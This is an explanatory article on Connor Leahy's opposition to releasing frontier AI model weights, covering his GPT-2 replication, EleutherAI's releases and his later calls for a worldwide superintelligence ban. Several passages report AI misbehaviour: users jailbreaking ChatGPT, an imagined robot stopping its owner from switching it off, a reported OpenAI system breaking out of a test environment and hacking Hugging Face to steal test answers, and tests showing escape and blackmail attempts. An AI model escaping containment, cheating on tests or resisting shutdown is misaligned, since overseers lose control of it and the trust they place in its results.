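# Connor Leahy's opposition to releasing frontier AI models openly, and the replies of open-source advocates

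## Who is Connor Leahy, and why did he withhold his copy of GPT-2 in 2019?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and campaigner who opposes the open release of frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. He also helped to publish some of the first large language models that anyone could download. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, with Leo Gao and Sid Black. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that the group set out to recreate GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a commercial service. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a company that researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend), and he ran it until 2026. He is now US Director of ControlAI, a campaign group that describes its American work as briefing members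 of Congress on the extinction risk from superintelligent AI and on the need to prohibit its development worldwide.

Advocates of open-source AI reject Leahy's case against release. Before this dispute, when he was an undergraduate, he announced that he would publish a model against its developer's wishes, but changed his mind a week later.

### What it means to release a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Training improves its predictions by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its developer, or modify it by training it further on texts they choose. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Many people say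 "open-source" when they mean only that the weights are public.

A developer can also keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website. It can then turn a customer away, watch for misuse or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, because other people have copies on their own machines. A developer that withholds a model by mistake can still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. Withholding the weights can also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the company Stability AI first offered in 2022 as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

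Researchers publish model weights largely out of scientific habit. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane explains that sharing a model lets other scientists check that it performs as its makers reported. But the model is also a working machine that people outside the field can put to other uses. Shevlane writes that such systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity". A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it, and much of the argument about GPT-2 was about whether releasing it carried any such risk.

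### The model and the copy

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, was trained on the text of 8 million web pages, and could continue almost any opening with about a page of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, and automating abuse, spam and phishing. The company therefore published only a version with 117 million weights and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the result, but hoped to gain time and to limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first.

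In May the company named its policy "staged release", which meant publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, after watching for misuse. It released a version with 345 million weights and shared the larger ones privately with selected partners. According to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers had seen the policy as a bid for publicity that also damaged academic openness, while people in AI policy had mostly been pleased.

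Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich when he tried to replicate the model OpenAI had not released, working from the company's published description. His technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, puts the work at around 200 hours, most of it in April and May, and his own spending at 600 to 800 euros. Google lent him its specialised AI chips for free through a programme for researchers, and whenever he ran short he mentioned it to the staff, who usually gave him more. He told Shevlane that he had basically given up when Google offered him a full cluster of the chips, and he valued the computing he used at about $43,000. Another student who copied GPT-2 told Shevlane that Google lent the chips because it wanted research papers that would show off its hardware.

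On 6 June 2019, Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already published two smaller models of the same design, one of them slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released.

Leahy made his case for release in an essay of about 11,000 words, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He argued that people exposed to such machine-written text might learn to deal better with misinformation. He was wary of relying on detection software, because people would then just trust a machine's judgment instead of their own. He also had less high-minded motives. He later told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information. He also thought the company had turned GPT-2 into "something magical, something scary", which made it far more attractive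 for a self-described hacker to copy than an ordinary model.

The copy was much worse than he had believed. When Leahy announced his change of mind, he also published an *Addendum* with corrected results, which OpenAI had helped him obtain. The results are given as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to each actual next word. A perplexity of 20 is roughly equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The last column below shows the best earlier results, which OpenAI had listed in February.

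| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Best model before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

On all three tests, the copy did worse than even the older models that GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy did not think it was as dangerous a text generator as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He blamed haste for his mistakes. He had let training and test data mix, which inflates a model's scores because it has been trained on the answers, and he had used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. The sample texts he had shown came from a version about halfway through training.

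The story that a student reproduced GPT-2 in his spare time, which still circulates, is therefore overstated, but it has some basis. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on a similar model named Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and could have done far better with another month and more data. Leahy also believed that he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. The episode is decent evidence that a capable amateur with borrowed hardware was close to matching OpenAI in mid-2019, but not that one had done so.

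### The argument that changed his decision

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his essay, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2. During the call, which lasted about an hour, Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, citing Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away with a much better opinion of OpenAI, whose staff he described to Shevlane as "just dudes". He was also somewhat more worried about the model's likely effects, but he still planned to release his copy.

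He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of how to build a superintelligent system safely. Shlegeris granted that the direct effects of releasing GPT-2 would not be very bad, and he did not defend OpenAI's view of the danger. He argued, roughly, that somebody will at some point build a model that really is dangerous. Its developers will need time to examine it before releasing it, and they will be less likely to take that time if rivals and colleagues punish delay. So a custom of respecting such delays has to exist before the dangerous model does, and in his view OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was an early attempt to start one. Breaking that custom would therefore do harm even if the model released was harmless.

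Leahy said he agreed completely and at once. About a week after his first essay, he argued in a second, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that careers and market share depend on being first, so safety precautions will suffer unless researchers can postpone a release without ridicule, even when their fears prove mistaken. He told Shevlane that the default had been "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem. He saw a small chance that the affair would end up in textbooks, and he did not like the idea of being remembered for breaking the norm before anyone else had.

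Leahy reversed his decision but kept most of his earlier opinions about GPT-2, though he held some of them less firmly. This was consistent, because Shlegeris's argument does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. It does assume, among other things, that habits formed around harmless models will carry over to harmful ones, and opinion on this was divided at the time. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had done little good for a model so easy to replicate but might set a precedent for later projects. One could at least as easily suppose that people who see caution applied to a harmless model will take the next warning less seriously. Clark has since had second thoughts about timing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing the decision to a bet on the markets, where one can be right about what is coming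 and still have little chance of being right about when.

The argument also depends on how much would be lost by withholding the model. Zellers thought that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers who cannot study a text generator cannot build defences against it. This would have been a serious reason for Leahy to release his copy if it had been as good as GPT-2. Because it was not, withholding it sacrificed almost nothing, and even a small chance that releasing it would spoil a useful norm could outweigh that loss.

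Leahy called the decision mostly symbolic, a signal of good faith for when someone succeeded where he had failed. His one practical worry was that another developer might use his weights as a "shortcut" to build a stronger model with less computing. He described that effect only as "non-zero".

### Argument or status?

One commenter on a web forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI doubted that arguments had changed Leahy's mind, and held that he gave way because important people made him feel valued. The commenter noted that much of Leahy's second essay was about his own personality and his expectation that nobody would notice him or that everyone would be hostile. If anonymous strangers had made the same arguments abusively, the commenter thought, Leahy would probably have released the model out of spite. The commenter added that because the copy had turned out to be poor,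 refusing on principle now made Leahy look better than releasing it.

The forum member who had opened the discussion answered that the timing did not fit. OpenAI was the high-status party, yet Leahy still intended to release the model after its staff had spent a friendly hour with him. He had also promised to read every reply, not just those from prominent people, and had answered some that were mostly sneering. As for embarrassment over the model's quality, Leahy wrote that learning of his failure had, if anything, tempted him to publish, because it removed most of the safety objections. The commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that respectful treatment had been a precondition for Leahy's change of mind but that the arguments probably still had to be made.

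The reply is a good one as far as OpenAI is concerned, but it is weaker for the conversation that mattered, the one with Shlegeris. Leahy greatly admired Shlegeris's institute, so nobody can now separate the effect of the new argument from the effect of his admiration for the speaker. The fear of becoming a famous bad example is also a concern about reputation. Still, one call was about misuse and the other about norms, and Leahy went on to write about the norms. It therefore seems more likely that the argument played a good part in persuading him.

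Another commenter objected that a cooperative person would have written to OpenAI privately and waited some days before issuing a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris, when asked, confirmed that he would not have got in touch if Leahy had not gone public.

### What became of GPT-2

The norm largely held through the summer. The AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 held back their larger models in deference to OpenAI, though AI21 said it thought the risk was overstated. In August OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none of them had yet released a full-size model.

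On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests, so the students had achieved the replication that Leahy had only announced. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code that Zellers's team had published for Grover, ran it on hardware that Google again supplied free, and estimated that one training run cost about $50,000. (By June 2024, Willison noted, training a model of this class cost around $20.) They defended the release by arguing that holding a model back protects the public only if others find it hard to build, and two master's students had just built it. They also argued that large language models were the best means of detecting machine-written text, so defenders ought to have one. They had asked the GPT-2 researchers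 for technical advice and received no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff. Apparently nobody put to them the argument that had persuaded Leahy to withhold his model. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model of its own.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) defends staged release as a way to allow time between versions to study risks and benefits. In one of these studies, OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which the company judged too low for a detector to be relied on alone. But readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), and OpenAI's *GPT-2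 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The lack of strong evidence deserves limited weight, because a model of full strength had been public for less than three months and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also acknowledged that a determined actor could build such a model without any release. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed under a pseudonym admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish.

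## Why did EleutherAI release its models, and where did it draw the line?

In June 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On a chat server for machine-learning enthusiasts, Leahy suggested trying to replicate it. He told VentureBeat that the project began as "something of a joke", but another member replied that they should really do it. Leahy still had access to Google's chips from his GPT-2 project. In July the two of them and a few others opened their own chat server, which they soon named EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI (2021) recalled in a history of its first year that they did not expect to get very far.

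In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the group's early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They worked unpaid and held nearly all their discussions in public. Training a model of GPT-3's size on Google's chips would have taken more than two years. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, offered its hardware free in return for an open model that its customers could use. A worldwide chip shortage delayed that plan, so the group trained smaller models in the meantime.

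| Release | Date | Number of weights | Share of GPT-3's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (a dataset) | January 2021 | none | none |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | up to 2.7 billion | 1.5% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 11% |

The Pile is a collection of about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, books and web pages. EleutherAI needed it because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. One member, Ben Wang, did almost all the work on GPT-J. Leahy said on a podcast that year that it was roughly comparable to the second-largest version of GPT-3 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 038*). GPT-NeoX-20B came closer to the largest version. EleutherAI (2022) reported that it averaged 49.3% on seven standard language tests, compared with 54.0% for GPT-3. These models were open source in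 the strict sense because the group published the code and training data along with the weights.

EleutherAI did not build a model as large as GPT-3, but by the end of 2022 others had publicly released models of that size. GPT-NeoX-20B was by then tied for sixth-largest among public language models. EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer depended on it for models, so it turned to studying models instead.

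### Access for safety research

In 2021 EleutherAI defended its plans in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which its later papers credit to Leahy. The main argument of the three in the post is that some important safety research is possible only with a large model's weights. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI system able to transform society would be a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, with more weights but no new scientific idea. In that case researchers could learn about the dangerous system by studying its harmless predecessors, but they would need large ones because some abilities do not appear in small models.

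Leahy also helped write the alignment section of *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the group's last big model. The section makes this case at greater length, explaining that a paid service does not let researchers inspect and alter the numbers inside a model or train it further. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its output, requires the first, and many methods of controlling a model require the second. Few people at the companies with large models worked on alignment, so withholding the weights shut out most of those who might have helped.

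Black and colleagues list seven works that earlier public models had made possible, including a method for finding and editing facts stored in a model. This is decent evidence that researchers used the models, though interest was uneven. EleutherAI also promised copies of GPT-NeoX-20B from various stages of its training to anyone who asked, but by the end of 2022 it had received no serious requests. Pythia, a family of models EleutherAI designed specifically for studying how training works, drew more interest, with two papers citing it within a week of its release that December.

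The argument also depends on the models being safe enough to release. EleutherAI inferred this from GPT-3, which had existed for about a year without causing a catastrophe, so models of its size were evidently not "world-endingly dangerous". The premise fails for a much stronger model, which would have no such history. Even for GPT-3, a year without catastrophe behind a paid service is weak evidence about what people will do with public weights. And if new abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow, that is a reason to study large models but also to be nervous about publishing the next size up.

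Leahy was probably less troubled by the gap because he considered misuse the smaller danger. He argued on the podcast that AI was advancing so fast that far more powerful systems would exist by the time malicious people had learned to use a given system on a large scale. The greater threat would then be a superhuman AI that nobody could control.

### The damage already done

EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI did more than 99% of GPT-3's damage when it published the paper, because the paper showed that building such a model was simple in principle and "the only secret was that it was possible". Anyone with enough money could then follow. The argument relies on the scaling laws, the observation that language models improve steadily as developers add weights, data and computing. The post names six large models that other organisations had already built, and cites OpenAI's estimate that it led its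 imitators by six months at best.

EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. It reasoned that those actors could get the technology anyway, so withholding it would mainly handicap everyone else.

The post gives no calculation for either figure. The heavy tail also supports release only if the most dangerous actors can afford to train their own models. A small group with terrible intentions and little money would belong in the same 1%, and a free download could give it a model it couldn't have trained itself. This hardly mattered with GPT-3, since nobody had shown that the model gave such a group much that it lacked, but it would matter a great deal with a model that could supply rare and dangerous expertise.

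EleutherAI added that if volunteers with donated hardware could build such a model, "just about anyone can". Its own record is evidence against this, since after a year and a half of work the volunteers had a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Wealthy companies could copy GPT-3, as the post's list shows, but most people could not, and fewer still can copy a model that costs far more to train. Leahy told VentureBeat that sufficiently large models would be out of reach for smaller actors. The claim that withholding is futile therefore gets weaker as the price of training rises, at least until cheaper methods bring it back down.

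Black and colleagues also distrusted restriction because the people who wanted to withhold language models did not propose to stop using the models themselves. They argued that a company or government able to train such a model was far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual". This may well be true, but it is the wrong comparison. Companies and governments keep their own models whether or not the weights are published. Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone at once, so the relevant danger is what the worst person among millions could do with it.

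### Disinformation

The post's remaining argument addresses the fear that language models would flood public discussion with convincing falsehoods, which had dominated the debate over GPT-2. EleutherAI replied that society was already vulnerable because troll farms were cheap and social media recommendation systems spread their output. It argued that a company that put its model behind a paid service gave up almost nothing and could claim to have contributed to safety, which the post likens to security theatre. The post calls language models a "Photoshop for text" and points out that nobody dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop or the study of image manipulation.

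Leahy told VentureBeat that anyone who wanted to produce extremist material would find a troll farm cheaper and easier than a language model. In the terms of the GPT-2 debate, he was claiming that the marginal risk was low, which is plausible for the models of 2021. The argument would fail for a model that did the work better than people and for much less money. The comparison with Photoshop is also limited. The public could learn to doubt photographs because a single fake rarely does irreparable harm, but people cannot adapt by trial and error to a misuse that is catastrophic the first time. Delay does not cure the weakness, but it may still be useful because it may give people time to build defences.

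The post weighs only the effects of the models themselves. It does not address the argument that had persuaded Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, that breaking a custom of caution does harm even when the model is harmless. Perhaps he thought the argument no longer applied, since OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 rather than holding it back for a few months to study its risks. But a reader who had followed him in 2019 could fairly have asked whether the custom still mattered.

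### The limit

EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what the model was capable of. Its example was a model with one quadrillion weights, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3 and 50,000 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B.

The number was an illustration, and the post sets no threshold. But its reasoning suggests that a model can be released when others of similar ability have existed for some time without disaster, and should be held back if it goes well beyond them. Black and colleagues applied much the same rule to GPT-NeoX-20B. They thought that its release would do little to advance AI because the leading companies already had better models, but they warned that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". They added that other developers should think carefully about what they release, how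 and when, which suggests that the group did not believe in releasing everything.

Stating the limit as a number of weights was nevertheless unwise, because ability does not depend on size alone, as the group's own results showed. In the first version of the paper, Black and colleagues reported that GPT-J, with about a thirtieth as many weights as the largest GPT-3, matched it on a test of mathematical problems.

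The limit also covered finished models better than ideas. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that some research does more harm than good when it spreads. They said that EleutherAI considered its major releases seriously but could not examine every public conversation in the same way, and relied on its members' sense of responsibility. The group's own account of GPT-3 implies that examining releases more closely than conversations was backwards. If most of the damage comes from learning that something is possible, openly discussing a new method could be riskier than releasing the weights of a model less capable than the leading ones.

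### Did EleutherAI speed up AI development?

Some people who worried about advanced AI thought the project did harm by speeding up AI progress, which would leave less time to solve alignment. The group acknowledged this possibility early on. In *The Pile* (2021), Gao, Biderman and colleagues, including Leahy, wrote that the dataset could bring powerful AI closer. They replied that halting technology is extremely difficult if not impossible, that alignment can be solved only through development, testing and "(hopefully non-existential) failure", and that advanced models will have to read morally objectionable text without imitating it. None of these replies shows that going faster is harmless. Although nobody can stop a technology, it may still be worth slowing down, and people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. The third reply is a reason not to censor training data and has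 no bearing on speed.

Black and colleagues give a better reply in the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B. They reasoned that since halting all work on more capable AI seemed infeasible, one should favour work that advances alignment more than capability. A model well behind the leading ones is of little use to the leading developers, but it helps researchers who have no such model a lot. In an online discussion, one critic correctly objected that people who care nothing for alignment can use the same weights, but that doesn't settle whether they or alignment researchers gained more.

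In 2022 an interviewer who had questioned Leahy for three hours tried to quantify this. He used the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper as his unit, so −1 means that much harm and +1 means an equal amount of benefit. For each effect he guessed a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value.

| Effect | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Drawing researchers to larger models | −0.1 | −0.025 |
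| Models the group might release later | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Drawing machine-learning researchers to alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members taking up alignment as a career | 0.25 | 1 |
| Drawing alignment researchers to the study of existing kinds of model | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A place for the two communities to talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Sum | −1 | 3.275 |

He concluded that EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm, but admitted that ranges like these cannot properly be added this way. Adding the ends gives another 80% range only if all eight effects rise and fall together. If they are independent, a bad result on one will usually come with better results on others, so the range for the total is narrower. If each effect also follows a bell curve centred on the middle of its range, the total is centred on the sum of the middles, about 1.14. Its half-width is the square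 root of the sum of the squared half-widths, about 0.84, so the total runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.0. This corrected range is more favourable to EleutherAI than his, but the inputs are still one sympathetic person's guesses.

The estimate's four rows on larger models and releases add up to between −1.9 and −0.025, a net harm across the whole range. All the net benefit comes from people who changed careers, became interested in alignment or met on the server. Taken at face value, the estimate supports EleutherAI as a community but counts against its releases. The two are not completely separable, though, because the promise of an open GPT-3 attracted many of the members.

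Another researcher compared how the developers of nine such models had published their work. He estimated that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have appeared about two months sooner, with a 90% range of one to six months. Meta, which had far more staff and money, would have finished its own copy of GPT-3 about two weeks sooner. These estimates are also judgements, but they suggest that withholding code delays volunteers more than it delays a large company. He was 90% confident that code published long after the original model speeds up the leading developers' next releases by no more than a month.

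That supports EleutherAI's view that its models were of little use to the leaders. The charge is stronger against the Pile, which was useful to anyone training a new model, however advanced. Meta used part of it to train its copy of GPT-3, and according to the interviewer, leading AI companies used it too.

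## What does Leahy argue now, and did he change his mind?

By June 2023, sixteen months after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B and three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Leahy was warning that the open release of a sufficiently advanced system would kill everyone. He argued this most fully that month in the Clearer Thinking interview *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023).

### The case against release

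Leahy's argument starts from the fact that nobody can tell from a language model's weights why it gave a certain answer or what it will do in a new situation. He pointed out that OpenAI had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and that users got around its efforts in about two hours. He thought this happened because nobody knew how to do better, not because OpenAI had been careless.

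He therefore expected the first useful, very powerful systems to be obedient but not safe. They would carry out harmful or ill-considered instructions as readily as good ones, and would avoid disaster only while their operators followed strict rules, which he pictured as a 200-page manual of things not to do. Breaking the rules would be easy and often make the system more powerful. A developer that kept the weights to itself could at least enforce the manual, but if the weights leaked or the developer published them, he expected people to remove the safeguards, and then "everyone dies".

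Leahy was sure that somebody would do it. He had come across people on Twitter who were trying to use AI to kill as many people as possible. He did not think they could build a dangerous system themselves, but they would not need to if they could download one for free. And once hobbyists everywhere were running a system on their own hardware, nobody would be able to shut it down.

In 2021, EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous people could get the technology anyway. In a 2022 interview with the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, Leahy's example of a dangerous user was still the Russian government. If a few hackers could build such models, so could that government. By 2023, he was worrying about people who could not build the models on their own.

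In November 2024, in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy described how a model can become more capable after training. A language model only produces text, but a program can feed that text back in and let the model search the web or run code, so that it pursues a goal over many steps. A program called AutoGPT did this with GPT-4 in 2023. Leahy thought people were still doing it badly, and that doing it well might be enough to turn a chatbot into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. He guessed that a dedicated group of hackers with a few graphics cards and Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, could already build AGI if they got very lucky.

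If abilities can grow in this way, tests before release cannot settle whether a model is safe to publish, because somebody may find a better way to use it after it is too late to recall. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on the guess about Llama 3, which is almost impossible to test because Leahy did not claim to know how the hackers would do it. The guess also fits poorly with the rest of his case, because if the published models are already enough, withholding the next one cannot remove the danger and can only keep the hackers' task from getting easier.

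### Why closed laboratories worry him more

Keeping weights private helps when a careful developer can control a system that the general public cannot be trusted with, but not when nobody can control it, because the developer's own copy is then enough to cause the disaster. Leahy expects AI more capable than people to be uncontrollable unless somebody solves alignment first.

His reason is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. A robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible will stop its owner from pressing the off button, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. A much more intelligent system would likewise push humanity aside, as engineers who dam a valley drown the ants in it. Spencer Greenberg, his interviewer, objected that people rarely pursue one goal above all else, because they have many competing drives. Leahy answered that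 most people also care about others, and that nobody knows how to build such care into a machine. That makes the danger believable but not certain, because a developer who cannot guarantee that a system will care about people may still end up with one that does.

The argument also implies that secrecy need not be permanent. In 2023 Leahy wanted developers to use their closely guarded systems to research how to build an AI so well aligned that nobody could misuse it, if that was possible. If they succeeded, his main objection to releasing that AI would no longer apply.

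Most of his demands therefore apply to companies that already keep their weights private. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In June he wanted governments to shut down the race altogether. He thought any laboratory with a powerful system should protect it as a nation-state would, and should have stopped publishing research years earlier so that nobody could rebuild the system from its papers. His position was slightly awkward because Conjecture, the AI company he headed, hoped to build a powerful system itself, one that would reason only in steps that people could check.

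By November 2024 Leahy was saying that no private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future, and that the decision belonged to humanity as a whole. He, Alfour and colleagues had just published *The Compendium*, a long introduction to the risk for readers without technical training. In Leahy's summary for the Future of Life Institute, it sorts the people trying to build AGI into believers in a coming utopia, large technology companies seeking power, people who think all new technology is good, people who want AI to replace humanity, and opportunists. None of these groups is defined by publishing model weights. Leahy thought the large companies were most likely to build AGI first, but that open-source developers had a chance because they are freer to try stranger ideas.

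The Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2025) records Leahy defining superintelligence as AI that is better than all humans at every relevant mental task and can act beyond human control. The last part of this definition assumes some of what he needs to prove. He asked Canada to prevent superintelligence from being developed on its soil and to start negotiating an international ban. He wanted the agreement to also restrict what he called precursors, such as AI systems that build better AI systems by themselves.

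Leahy repeated the call for a ban in April 2026, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026), and proposed a worldwide arrangement in which countries check one another's compliance. He thought countries should be as ready to defend themselves against anyone who built superintelligence anyway as they are against weapons of mass destruction. He cited nuclear licensing as a model because a designer must convince the regulator that a reactor is safe before anyone builds it. He added that nobody yet knows how to show that superintelligence is safe, so a licensing rule would amount to a ban for now.

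In both hearings, the "reckless actors" Leahy complained about were the companies racing to build superintelligence, and he did not ask for limits on open release in either opening statement. A worldwide ban on building superintelligence would also prevent its open release, but it would not settle whether less capable models should be released openly. In his recommendations to the two committees, Leahy did not specify a level of capability above which weights should stay private.

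In an interview summarised in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), Leahy again said he wanted superintelligence to be illegal everywhere, whoever builds it. He described an OpenAI system that had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. If that account is right, keeping the system on the company's own computers did not protect outsiders from it.

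### Secrecy at Conjecture

Leahy ran Conjecture by the rule he recommended to others. In 2022 he described its policy as non-disclosure by default, meant to contain infohazards, which are true information whose spread could cause harm. He thought alignment research was especially likely to produce them, because a model that does what its user wants is usually also more capable, so a researcher working on alignment may stumble on a large gain in capability. Staff were to keep results inside the company until they had judged them harmless, since nobody can take back a published idea. He compared this to wearing a seatbelt, and expected to publish most of the work eventually.

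He also wanted his researchers to be able to object to a publication without harming their careers. He had heard that safety staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted to keep the company's findings about its Chinchilla model secret, and that colleagues working to make models more capable strongly opposed them. Shlegeris had raised the same worry with him in 2019, and at Conjecture Leahy could address it with a company rule.

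A researcher who had known some of the founders at EleutherAI thought that only a few of Conjecture's public posts were as good as one would expect from the team, and suggested that the policy's secrecy might be one reason. Conjecture said that many people had expressed support for the policy but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one.

Caution protects little if only one small company practices it, because anyone else who has the same idea can publish it. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that he had seen since GPT-2 how a program might turn a language model into an agent, and that this worried him so much that he hardly spoke of it for years. Once AutoGPT appeared, he saw no further point in keeping quiet. His silence may have delayed such programs, but nobody can say by how long.

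### "Not a deep shift"

Around April 2023, the writer of a forum post on open-source AI suggested that Leahy's beliefs had changed between EleutherAI and Conjecture. Leahy commented that Conjecture was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing". He wrote that EleutherAI had never favoured releasing everything, at least while he led it. He said it had released certain models for specific reasons, would not have released one that advanced the frontier, and had delayed or withheld some of its discoveries. The writer thanked him and removed the claim. The removal is not evidence that Leahy was right, and his statements from each period are a better test of whether his beliefs changed.

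| When | Danger he saw in the models of the day | Whether withholding or stopping could work | What he recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Low | Withholding can buy time if researchers respect delays | Keep his copy of GPT-2 private |
| 2021 | Low at GPT-3's size | Withholding is futile once the paper is out | Release models that are behind the leaders, hold back unprecedented ones |
| 2022 | Low enough for the benefits of release to outweigh it | A developer might hold back a dangerous model, but nobody can halt AI | The same, with more people working on alignment |
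| 2023 | Not yet catastrophic, but close | Yes, if governments step in | Stop publishing, guard the strongest systems, end the race |
| 2024 | Llama 3 might be enough to build AGI | Yes, through politics | Keep private companies from building AGI |
| 2025–26 | Tests showed attempts to escape and to blackmail | Yes, though it is hard | Ban superintelligence worldwide |

Leahy's account holds up on the principle. EleutherAI said in 2021 that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, and he repeated this to the Open Source Initiative a year later. He added that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous system, and that it would be good if its makers felt able to keep it to themselves. In another interview in 2022, he said EleutherAI had made at least two discoveries before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers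 by having it write out its reasoning first. The group published it later. The evidence for this is mainly his word, though he named someone he believed had seen an early draft.

He also kept his view that the paper, not any later release, caused most of the damage from GPT-3. In 2021 this was a reason to publish a copy, since the paper had already made the discovery public. The same view is a reason to keep quiet about a discovery that nobody has announced yet, and in 2023 he was urging everyone to stop publishing.

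Leahy did change his mind about whether anyone can stop AI development. "Telling people not to do AI is hopeless," he told the Open Source Initiative, because AI was far too profitable and people could not coordinate. He also did not think a halt was desirable. Within about a year, he said he had become convinced that coordination was quite achievable, and he had no patience with developers who claimed that their incentives left them no choice. He was encouraged that the public disliked the AI race and that governments wanted to do something about it.

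In 2022 Leahy argued that the pursuit of profit defeats attempts to coordinate. He was talking about AI in general, and he now wants to ban only the most dangerous kind. That difference does little to reconcile the two positions, because his 2022 argument applies at least as strongly to the most valuable systems. The change matters for open release because much of EleutherAI's case was that withholding a model was futile, since others would build it anyway. If governments can stop others from building a model, publishing a copy may defeat that effort.

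He also became less hopeful about understanding the models. In 2022 he called it "completely false" that neural networks are black boxes, meaning systems whose workings nobody can see, and expected researchers to understand them much better very soon. In 2023 he called GPT-4 a black box and said that people had no idea how such systems work, which he softened to "basically no idea" when Greenberg queried it. By December 2025 he thought that even 3% was a slightly generous estimate of how much people understood. These statements do not strictly contradict one another, since a system can be possible to study and still be poorly understood. But EleutherAI's main argument for release was that outsiders with the weights would work out what happens inside, and this benefit does less to offset the risk if they have learned little.

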